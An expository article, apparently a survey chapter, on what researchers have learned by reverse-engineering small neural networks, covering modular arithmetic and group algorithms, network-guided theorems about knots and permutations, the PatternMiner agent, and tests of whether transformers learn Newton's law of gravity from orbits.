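The extra factor makes the method unreliable when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

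When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in that network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have considered 75% a decent fit and attributed the rest to noise.

As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed attention from constant to fully learned, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular arrangements, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study.

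Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later cast doubt on the clock in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They reanalysed both kinds of network, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published, and plotted the inputs to all the hidden units that share a frequency for every pair of numbers. If attention had already added the angles, the points would lie on a circle. In both the clock and pizza networks, the points instead filled a disc, which is the shape that comes from simply adding two positions on a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

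If they are right, the 2023 interventions confirmed the frequencies and, to a good approximation, the scoring formula, but not the account of how the network combines the two numbers in the step between. Deleting a frequency shows that the network needs it, but not how the network uses it.

### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute arose over a wider class of tasks. Addition on a clock is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements. The rule must be associative, one element must leave the others unchanged when combined with them, and every element must have an inverse. Another example is $S_5$, the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two elements means doing one reordering after the other.

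Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn all finite groups by one algorithm. It comes from representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns each element $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$ in such a way that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. On their account, a network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

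$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})$$

The trace is largest when $c = ab$. For clock addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the modular addition formula is a special case. In a network trained on $S_5$, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and deleting the rest did not change the loss.

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network stores or multiplies matrices, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is +1 or −1. Nearly all the hidden units responded to cosets. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all reorderings that put a particular object in a particular place. A unit that responds to such a coset adds a number that depends on the first reordering to a number that depends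 on the second. The two numbers cancel exactly when the combined reordering puts, say, object 5 in place 1. Twenty-five such checks are enough to identify any of the 120 reorderings.

Both accounts fit the network's outputs because the scores they predict differ only by a constant. If a network scores $c$ by counting the places where $ab$ and $c$ agree, that count is always one more than the trace in the standard representation, which is one of the two representations Chughtai and colleagues had found. Multiplying matrices and counting agreements therefore rank the candidates in the same order, and nobody could tell from the outputs alone which one the network does.

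Interventions can distinguish the coset account from the matrix account. In the coset account, a unit should signal whether its two inputs cancel, and ReLU does this badly because it also outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which outputs zero only when the inputs cancel. The average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to about $4 \times 10^{-13}$. The matrix account gives no reason to expect any improvement, so this is good evidence for the coset account.

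Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both sides had missed. The weights contain small sets of vectors that the group's matrices shuffle among themselves. For $S_5$ these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object the group permutes, and for $S_4$ they can be the corners of a tetrahedron. The matrices that shuffle the vectors form a representation, and the reorderings that send one given vector to another form a coset, so researchers looking for either would find it.

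They also set a much stricter test for an explanation. A program must use the network's weights and the proposed explanation to prove a minimum accuracy, preferably with less computation than trying every input. The proof doesn't assume the explanation is correct, so a wrong one can only weaken the guarantee. For $S_5$, the proof based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than trying every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the remaining 55% of networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof method is too loose.

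### One template for all of them

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for a single description that would cover the clock, pizza and coset results. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder restricts the number to a coset, here a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number in that range belongs to both cosets.

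This does not work directly for 113, which is prime and can't be split into smaller clocks. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that sit close together on the circle at some frequency. At frequency 40, for example, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 48 and 65. A hidden unit is active when the answer lies in one of these sets. Each frequency indicates the answer roughly, and a handful of frequencies together identify it.

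They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose a network adds up $m$ equally weighted cosines at random frequencies. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 113$, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by at least a tenth of its score. Nanda and colleagues found a similar number, three to five. In networks trained on many moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

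The template covers the earlier accounts because it doesn't specify how a network carries out each step. This makes it more likely to hold for the next network, but predicting the effect of a particular change to the weights still requires those details. The best evidence for the template is its prediction about logarithmic growth, which could easily have turned out to be wrong.

### Multiplication and the choice of coordinates

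Modular multiplication looked much messier than addition. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on it used all frequencies at once rather than a few. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that these studies had put the numbers in the wrong order.

Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and its exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For instance, 81 is $3^4$ and 17 is $3^5$ (243 minus twice 113), so their product is $3^9$, or 21. Nguyen trained a transformer like Nanda's on multiplication and sorted the numbers by exponent before applying the Fourier transform. In this order, 496 of the 512 hidden units had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The network's stored values for the numbers had four main frequencies in the new order.

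Nguyen found the same pattern for ten primes and in about 80% of training runs modulo 113. But the evidence is a pattern in weights and activations, and Nguyen did not use interventions like those of Stander and colleagues. Given the problems with the clock explanation, the details of how the network adds the exponents should be treated as provisional.

### Why training finds waves

Reverse-engineering a finished network doesn't explain why training produced waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for two-layer networks. At the start of training, every hidden unit contains a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out largest and best aligned with the output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, until the unit contains only that frequency. This also explains why different runs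 of the same network end up with different frequencies. Each unit alone gives a noisy signal for the right answer, but in a large enough network the units' errors cancel.

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to every finite group. They prove that, with probability one over the random starting weights, each hidden unit ends up with a single irreducible representation (one that does not break down into smaller ones), or with that representation and its mirror image. The unit keeps only a one-dimensional slice of that representation's matrix.

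This supports the view that representations are the right terms for describing what these networks learn, but it doesn't show that the networks multiply whole matrices. The theorem also covers only two-layer networks that are trained on the complete table of answers and whose hidden units square their input instead of applying ReLU. The coset results came from ReLU networks, so the theorem does not settle that dispute.

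*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that the analysis of modular addition assumes from the start that waves are the right way to describe the weights. Waves can represent modular addition, but this does not imply that training must find them. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

### How much was new to mathematicians

Mathematicians learned nothing new about addition or permutations from these networks. Fourier analysis is about two centuries old, the representation theory of finite groups dates from the 1890s, and the Chinese remainder theorem is far older than either. The algorithms are the closest thing to a discovery. Zhong and colleagues knew of no earlier description of the pizza algorithm, and Chughtai and colleagues knew of none for their matrix method, though the networks may not actually use that method. Neither algorithm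 has much practical use, since an ordinary computer adds two numbers modulo 113 almost instantly.

There are new theorems, such as the ones about training and the logarithmic bound on frequencies, but they are about networks, and people proved them by studying how networks behave. (Trained networks have also helped mathematicians to find new theorems about knots and permutations.)

Extracting the algorithms depended heavily on mathematics the researchers already knew. Nanda and colleagues could recognise waves in a table of weights because Fourier analysis is a standard tool. Researchers who studied multiplication without using discrete logarithms to reorder the numbers saw no clear pattern, although the structure was there. A network that solved a problem using unknown mathematics might look just as messy, and no known theory would suggest a better order for the numbers.

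Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, tested how much group theory someone could extract from such networks beyond their answers. Probes reliably detected whether both inputs belonged to certain subgroups (smaller groups inside the larger one), although the training data contained no mention of subgroups. The networks also showed hints of commutativity, the rule that $a+b$ equals $b+a$. During training, a network's answers to $a+b$ and $b+a$ began to match sooner than its answers to other pairs with the same sum.

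But Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that the networks treat zero as special. When they left a number out of training altogether, no network could reliably add zero to it, though anyone who understands that adding zero changes nothing could do so with a number they had never seen. The researchers could not determine whether the networks had never learned this idea or the tests were too crude to detect it.

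## Theorems about knots and permutations found by way of trained networks

Studying networks that had learned modular arithmetic led researchers to mathematics that was already known. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), by a team of DeepMind researchers and university mathematicians, reported two cases that led to new mathematics. In both, mathematicians suspected that one property of an object might determine another but did not know how. The team computed both properties for many examples and trained a network to predict one from the other. If such a network predicts much better than chance, the properties are related in the data, and feature attribution can show which inputs matter to the prediction. Mathematicians then try to state the relation exactly and prove it.

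When a trained network suggests a conjecture, the last step is to prove it, and the proof doesn't depend on the network. The philosopher Eamon Duede has argued that the network's opacity is therefore harmless in such cases. A chess player who learns an idea from AlphaZero has no comparable way to prove it.

### From 2.7 million knots to one inequality

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends glued together. Mathematicians tell knots apart by computing invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however one moves the string without cutting it.

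One of these, the signature $\sigma(K)$ of a knot $K$, comes from algebra. To compute it, one draws a suitable set of loops on a surface whose edge is the knot, like a soap film on a bent wire. One then records in a table how many times each loop winds around a copy of every loop lifted slightly off the surface, and makes the table symmetric. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of this table minus the number of negative ones. It is always even, and it changes sign when one replaces the knot with its mirror image.

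Other invariants come from geometry. The space around most knots has exactly one natural hyperbolic geometry, a kind of curved geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°. Volumes and lengths in that space are therefore invariants of the knot. The team wanted to know whether these hyperbolic invariants were related to the signature. A relationship would link two quite separate ways of studying knots.

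In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) divides what followed into eleven steps. The mathematicians chose about twelve hyperbolic invariants and computed them, along with the signature, for 2.7 million knots. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to predict the signature, and it was right 78% of the time. Using attribution, they then found that three of the input numbers were enough for nearly the same accuracy.

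All three numbers describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot. Cutting this surface along two loops and unrolling it gives a parallelogram. One side, the longitudinal translation $\lambda$, comes from a loop that runs once along the knot, and the other, the meridional translation $\mu$, comes from a loop that goes around the string. If the parallelogram lies in the complex plane with its first side along the real axis, $\lambda$ is a positive real number and $\mu = a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are the other two numbers.

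The mathematicians now looked for a geometric quantity that combined them. A straight line on the tube that leaves the meridian at a right angle eventually meets it again. By then it has travelled one longitude minus some multiple $s$ of the meridian. The right angle means that $(\lambda - s\mu)/\mu$ has no real part, so

$$s = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu) = \frac{\lambda a}{a^2 + b^2}$$

They called $s$ the natural slope. For example, $\lambda = 10$ and $\mu = 0.5 + i$ give a slope of 5/1.25 = 4. Their plot of signature against slope showed that the signature was roughly half the slope, so it would be about 2 in this example. The slope alone predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, as well as the network had with all twelve invariants.

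They first conjectured that the error in this rule depends only on the volume of the space around the knot:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Suspecting that a particular class of knots might break the conjecture, they generated about 36,000 of them and found counterexamples.

Twisting shows how the conjecture can fail. If three parallel strands of a knot are twisted together through $q$ full turns, the slope changes by about $9q$ and the signature by about $4q$, so the gap between the slope and twice the signature grows by about $q$. The volume stays below a fixed limit no matter how large $q$ becomes, but the space now contains a closed loop around the twisted strands that gets shorter with every turn.

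The injectivity radius, $\mathrm{inj}(K)$, picks up such loops. Around any point of the space one can inflate a ball until it bumps into itself, and the injectivity radius is the smallest size at which this happens, leaving aside the region right next to the knot. A very short loop makes it very small. The team put it into the denominator and proved that some constant $c$ works for every hyperbolic knot:

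$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \;\le\; c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}$$

The theorem is looser than the pattern in the data. It limits how much the signature can differ from half the slope, but this limit is tight only for knots with a small volume and no short loops. The theorem doesn't explain why the slope predicts the signature exactly for 78% of the knots in the collection.

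### The network's share of the work

Davis counts eleven steps in the work, of which machine learning did only two. The network's 78% accuracy indicated that a relation existed, and attribution narrowed twelve inputs to three. The team in effect learned only which inputs mattered, since nobody recovered a formula from the network's weights. People chose the candidate invariants, invented the slope, stated both conjectures, thought of where the first might fail and proved the second. Specialised non-AI software produced the data, and Davis suspects that this took more sophisticated computing than the network did.

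Davis also doubts that the job needed a neural network. Networks do best on problems such as vision, where each example has thousands of low-level inputs and the answer depends on them in complicated ways. This problem had twelve inputs, only three of them relevant, and a simple formula approximately related those three to the answer. He argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. A plain linear regression on the raw inputs would have fit poorly, because the formula divides by $a^2 + b^2$, but standard methods for fitting curved relations have existed for decades.

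Davis did not run the comparison, but *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later gave his objection some support. It returned to the knots with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a separate curve for each connection instead of applying the same fixed curve at every unit. A small network of this kind is easier to read, because people can plot its curves and look for familiar functions. The one used for the knots had about 200 adjustable numbers, roughly a thousandth as many as the original network, and it predicted the signature with 81.6% accuracy and pointed to the same translations.

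Liu and colleagues then used the method to search for relations among all the invariants, without specifying the signature as the quantity to predict. It found the link between the signature and the translations, a relation between the translations and the volume of the tube, and one between the injectivity radius and the length of the shortest loop. Mathematicians already knew all three, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the method's findings were probably reliable but that it had not yet discovered anything new. Their study shows that a far smaller model could have produced the clue, though they knew in advance that there was one to find.

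### Permutations and the combinatorial invariance conjecture

The second result concerns permutations, the ways of ordering a list. An inversion is a pair of items in the wrong order, so 1234 has none and 3412 has four. One permutation lies below another in Bruhat order if a series of swaps, each increasing the number of inversions, turns the first into the second. The permutations between the two form a Bruhat interval. A drawing of the interval has a dot for each permutation and an arrow for each swap. The interval from 1234 to 3412 has 14 dots, but some intervals in the study had 362,880.

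Every such pair of permutations also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which appears in the study of symmetry and of certain geometric spaces. For 1234 and 3412 it is $1 + q$. These polynomials are usually computed with a complicated recurrence that uses the permutation labelling each dot. In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which states that two intervals with the same unlabelled diagram always have the same polynomial. The diagrams are so large that mathematicians had trouble developing an intuition for which features might matter.

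Davies and colleagues trained a network on about 24,000 unlabelled diagrams and their polynomials. They modelled its design on the way people compute the polynomials from labelled intervals. The network predicted the four coefficients with accuracies from 63% to 98%, which was some encouragement that the conjecture was true. The team then tried different ways of presenting the interval, and accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99% with one subgraph that earlier mathematical work had suggested.

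Attribution showed, unexpectedly, that these more accurate networks relied especially on extremal reflections, the swaps that involve the first or last item. This led the mathematicians to the hypercube decomposition, which splits an interval into a simpler interval and a collection of cubes of various dimensions. They proved a formula that gives the polynomial from the right decomposition. But an interval can have many decompositions, and the proof guarantees only that one of them works, without a way to recognise it when the labels are missing. The team conjectured that every decomposition works, which would have settled the invariance conjecture for permutations.

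Davis does not extend his objection about the knot work to the permutation work, because the inputs there are enormous and their relation to the answer is complex. He still thinks nearly every stage relied on deep mathematical knowledge, from designing the network to choosing the subgraphs, and would like to know how many subgraphs the team tried without success. He also thinks "guiding human intuition" is the wrong name for what either network did. In his view, a network mostly shows that many possible conjectures are false and that a few deserve study. That seems a fair description of the knot work, but it slightly understates the network's role in finding the extremal reflections, which no one had listed as candidates to test.

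Barkley and Gaetz (2024) followed up on the hypercube formula in *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, proving logical links between it and several related recurrences. Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026), in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, settled part of the original question by proving that the unlabelled diagram determines the coefficient of $q$. Their proof holds for all Coxeter groups, a broad class of groups generated by reflections that includes the permutation groups.

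An internal OpenAI language model then proved the whole conjecture, so the labels are unnecessary. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 along with hundreds of other manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes results that took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most of the results came from one fixed procedure, in an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The model may have known the papers on hypercube decompositions, so the 2021 network may have contributed indirectly, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that anyone trained a network on Bruhat intervals and extracted the proof from what it had learned.

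The older line of work is still useful after the proof. Libedinsky (2026), in *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities*, distinguishes the conjecture that the unlabelled diagram determines the polynomials from the problem of defining them directly from the diagram, which he describes as still wide open. The hypercube formula would give such a definition for permutations if every decomposition works. A stronger form of the conjecture, which breaks each interval into smaller families of paths, was also unsettled when Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) wrote *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*.

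### An algorithm for Dyck paths

In both 2021 cases, people learned which inputs a network relied on and worked out the rest themselves. In *Discovering a Zeta map algorithm on Dyck paths via mechanistic interpretability* (2026), Huang, Jackson and Lee obtained a whole procedure from a small transformer, which makes their work closer to the modular arithmetic studies.

A Dyck path goes from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner in steps up or to the right, without dropping below the diagonal. A grid of side 2 has two such paths and a grid of side 3 has five. The zeta map turns each Dyck path into another one of the same size, and no two paths give the same result. On the grid of side 2, it swaps the two paths. Mathematicians use the map because it converts one way of measuring a path into another. For instance, a count of certain pairs of rows in the old path equals the area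 between the new path and the diagonal.

Huang and colleagues derived an algorithm from the transformer. It traverses the path, and they proved that it is equivalent to the zeta map under their way of labelling paths. Mathematicians could already compute the zeta map, so the new part is the procedure, as with the pizza algorithm for modular addition. The proof covers every Dyck path, including sizes the transformer was never given, but it does not show whether the transformer itself follows the algorithm.

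### PatternMiner

All of these studies relied on mathematicians to choose the data, interpret the network and state the conjecture. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gave those jobs to a language-model agent. The agent starts from a broad objective, such as finding when a certain family of numbers is zero. It picks a prediction task, generates examples with mathematical software and trains a small model, anything from a single yes-or-no threshold to a transformer. Then it inspects the model, states a conjecture, compares it with the literature and searches for counterexamples. If it finds any, it revises the conjecture or trains another model. It can attempt a proof at any point, and every proof goes through adversarial review.

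Zeng and colleagues tried the system on five problems from the mathematician Richard Stanley's 2000 survey. The problems concern coefficients and sums that arise in the algebra of permutations and symmetric polynomials. A whole number that is never negative often counts something, as the coefficient of $x^k$ in $(x+1)^n$ counts the ways to choose $k$ things from $n$. For four of the problems, Stanley asked what the numbers count. For the fifth, he asked whether they are always non-negative.

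| Stanley's problem | New results | Known or failed results |
|---|---|---|
| 10: Kronecker coefficients | No new theorem | Two known bounds; an attempt to extend one of them was false |
| 11: Schubert structure constants | A limit on one way of detecting zeros; an inequality that proves two recent conjectures | Two known conditions |
| 12: Row sums of character tables | A formula and an efficient algorithm for some families | A learned rule for pairing positive and negative terms failed on new cases |
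| 16: Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | Restrictions on any failure of invariance at length 13 | Invariance up to length 12 |
| 18: Monomial immanants | Non-negativity for a larger family of coefficients | None |

These are real theorems, but they only partly answer Stanley's questions. The one about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials concerns intervals of length 13, where length is the difference in inversions between an interval's top and bottom permutations. Mathematicians already knew that invariance held up to length 12. The agent proved that a failure at length 13 would have to involve orderings of 12 items and a polynomial whose $q^6$ coefficient is at least 126. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's proof, which rules out failures of every length, has since subsumed this result.

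Reading the small models mostly led the agent to results mathematicians already knew. Transformers trained on the Schubert problem suggested a condition that Allen Knutson had published in 2003. Tree models trained on Kronecker coefficients gave most weight to a few features, which led the agent to classical inequalities. The new theorems came more from algebra and the search for difficult examples. In the Kazhdan–Lusztig study, for instance, the best simple models classified 30 of 33 cases correctly but failed on a pair that the agent had held back, and the theorem came from computation and algebraic argument. Zeng and colleagues also had a language model sort the agent's moves towards conjectures into five kinds. Of 67 moves, 11 started from a feature that a model had found useful, the fewest of any kind. The most common kind, with 17, was switching to a different question.

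The agent's worst fault was that it kept collecting examples without drawing a general conclusion. A Schubert structure constant counts nested arrangements, such as a point on a line in a plane, that satisfy conditions given by three permutations. One way to show that the count is zero is to keep only some of the dimensions and find that the conditions already conflict. The agent kept finding zeros that required five dimensions, then six, then seven. Zeng and colleagues had to tell it to look for a general construction, and it then proved that no fixed number of dimensions is always enough. In other cases the agent misapplied a published theorem because the paper stated some of the conditions pages earlier. Some of its interpretations of models confirmed known facts, and others it could not condense into a conjecture.

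Zeng and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading networks, with random projections, which are weighted sums of a network's activations with random weights. They computed 1,024 autoencoder features and 1,024 random projections from the activations of a transformer trained on the Schubert problem, then found the one of each kind that best identified the zeros. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a feature ranks a randomly chosen zero above a randomly chosen non-zero, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best autoencoder feature scored 0.9854 and the best random projection 0.9855.

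A feature can predict a mathematical property almost perfectly without being a meaningful part of the network. Information about zeros was evidently so easy to find in these activations that one of a thousand random directions was enough to detect them. Someone who looked only at the score of 0.9854 would probably have thought the autoencoder had isolated the network's concept of a zero. Sparse autoencoders may still be better at separating several ideas, which this test did not measure.

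Causal interventions worked better. Zeng and colleagues trained another transformer to choose a swap that would keep a structure constant positive when applied to one of the permutations. They gave two agents the transformer's choices on the same 320 pairs of examples and asked each to write an explicit rule for choosing valid swaps. Only one agent also saw the results of interventions, in which the researchers ran the transformer on one example of a pair, swapped in what an attention head had computed for the other, and recorded how the choice changed.

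The rule from the agent with this evidence chose valid swaps for both examples in 214 of 249 new pairs (85.9%), while the rule from the agent without it did so in 174 (69.9%). Both rules succeeded on 168 pairs, only the first on 46, and only the second on six. The 249 pairs came from only 22 groups of related permutations, and when each group counts equally, the difference narrows to 80.3% against 70.8%.

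Each condition had only one 60-minute session, so the result may be due to chance. The better rule also included two mathematical ideas missing from the other, and the second agent might have thought of them without the interventions. Repeating the sessions ten or twenty times would help to distinguish these possibilities from a real effect of the interventions. The transformer produced valid swaps for both examples in 248 of the 249 pairs, so even the better rule left out part of what the transformer had learned.

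## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Physicists cannot use a proof to settle whether an idea drawn from a network is right, as mathematicians can, so it matters much more to them whether a network that predicts well has learned something true. Planetary orbits are a good test case because the law a network should find is already known.

Astronomy has two explicit theories of the same orbits. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler, working from Tycho Brahe's observations, described their shape and timing. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the square of its period $T$ divided by the cube of its distance $R$ is the same for every planet. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between any two masses:

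$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Kepler's laws are enough to predict where a planet will be next year. Newton's law of gravity implies Kepler's laws and also covers tides, cannonballs and the planets' pull on each other.

*Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) describes a symbolic regression program that retraces the path from planetary orbits to the law of gravity. A body of mass $m$ on a circular orbit needs an inward force of $4\pi^2 mR/T^2$. Kepler's third law gives $T^2 = 4\pi^2R^3/(GM)$, where $M$ is the mass of the Sun. Substituting this for $T^2$ gives $GMm/R^2$, the law of gravity. But the program needed numerical values for the force, which the researchers had computed from the motion with Newton's second law, $F = ma$, so the idea that there was a force to look for came from people.

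### A network with Newton's mechanics built in

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) recovered the law of gravity from a network trained on data from the real solar system. The data came from NASA and covered 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals from 1980 to 2013, with the last three years kept for testing.

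They used a graph network, which represents each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a connection. For every pair, a small neural network takes in the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number $v$ for each, and computes an interaction $e_{ij}$. The acceleration of body $i$ is then

$$a_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_j e_{ij}, \qquad e_{ji} = -e_{ij}$$

Training adjusts the small network and the numbers $v_i$ together until the predicted accelerations match the data. Since $v_i$ divides the total interaction, it plays the role of mass, and $e_{ij}$ plays the role of force.

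The trained network's accelerations were off by about 0.2%, but the orbits it simulated drifted away from the true ones within months. Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on 500 input–output examples from the small network, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and brevity was

$$\vec F = -\,\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

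which is Newton's law, since the vector $\vec r$ has length $r$ and cancels one of the three powers. They put the formula in place of the small network and fitted the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%, and the simulated orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The extracted theory therefore predicted better than the network it came from.

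The network's design contained a lot of physics. Dividing by $v_i$ applies Newton's second law, and setting $e_{ji}$ to $-e_{ij}$ applies his third. Lemos and colleagues also assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies, that they add up, and that only relative positions matter. They rotated the training data at random so that no direction in space was special, and they gave the network distances on a logarithmic scale, on which an inverse-square law is a straight line. This left the masses to be found, along with how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and displacement. That relationship is the law of gravity, and finding it in real data with unknown masses was not trivial. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they needed these assumptions, and they argue that no method can discover a theory without some.

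### A transformer with no physics built in

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied planetary orbits without building mechanics into the network. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in each sequence. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens, the discrete symbols that a transformer reads. The training data contained 20 billion tokens.

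The transformer predicted orbits very well, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that predictions account for) above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planet had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics. They reasoned that physicists can learn a new quantity from few examples because they know which variables matter. In Newton's mechanics these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state of the system. A network that has learned the same theory should also generalise from few examples in a way that depends on the state. In other words, it should have an inductive bias towards functions of the state. Their inductive bias probe measures this in five steps:

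1. Choose a theory to test and write down its state. For a planet and its star, this is six numbers: two masses, two coordinates and two components of velocity.
2. Make up 100 small tasks. Each has 100 examples that pair a stretch of orbit with a randomly weighted sum of the six numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each task, which means continuing its training on the new examples.
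4. Run all 100 copies on the same unseen orbits. For each pair of inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, compute how close the predictions are on average across the tasks $D$:

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

5. Compute the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the two.

Here $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on task $D$. If the network generalises from the state, the copies should make similar predictions for inputs that get similar predictions from the oracle. They mostly did not. They often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

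A more direct test gave the same answer. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system, using 1% of the true values, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. One result was

$$F \propto \left(\sin\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\Big)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$$

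Four more samples of predictions gave four other formulas. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues take this to suggest that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That is probably too strong, because all five samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which is a single fixed function. More likely, no short formula fits those predictions, so the search returns a different meaningless formula for each sample. Either way, the transformer failed to apply the inverse-square law.

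The oracle also received the planet's mass, but this advantage does not explain the failure. A planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its orbit around a much heavier star, because the mass cancels out of the planet's own acceleration. (For the same reason, Lemos and colleagues had trouble estimating the masses of Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.) In the test on our solar system, however, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass made no difference. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses, and the search still returned an incorrect law, $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

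They ran a small version of the test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could presumably state Newton's law if asked, so knowing an explicit theory did not ensure that they used it.

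An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict well without learning the underlying theory. Vafa and colleagues took a network that predicted legal moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The network had kept enough information to predict legal moves and lost the rest. Similarly, an ellipse is enough to predict a planet's next position without the law of gravity.

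### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure and trained smaller transformers that avoided it. They changed how the network receives positions, how it handles its own errors, and how much of the past trajectory it can use.

The first problem was the position tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with its own random list of 768 numbers, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to these lists in the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, and recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Over a range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), that corresponds to a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

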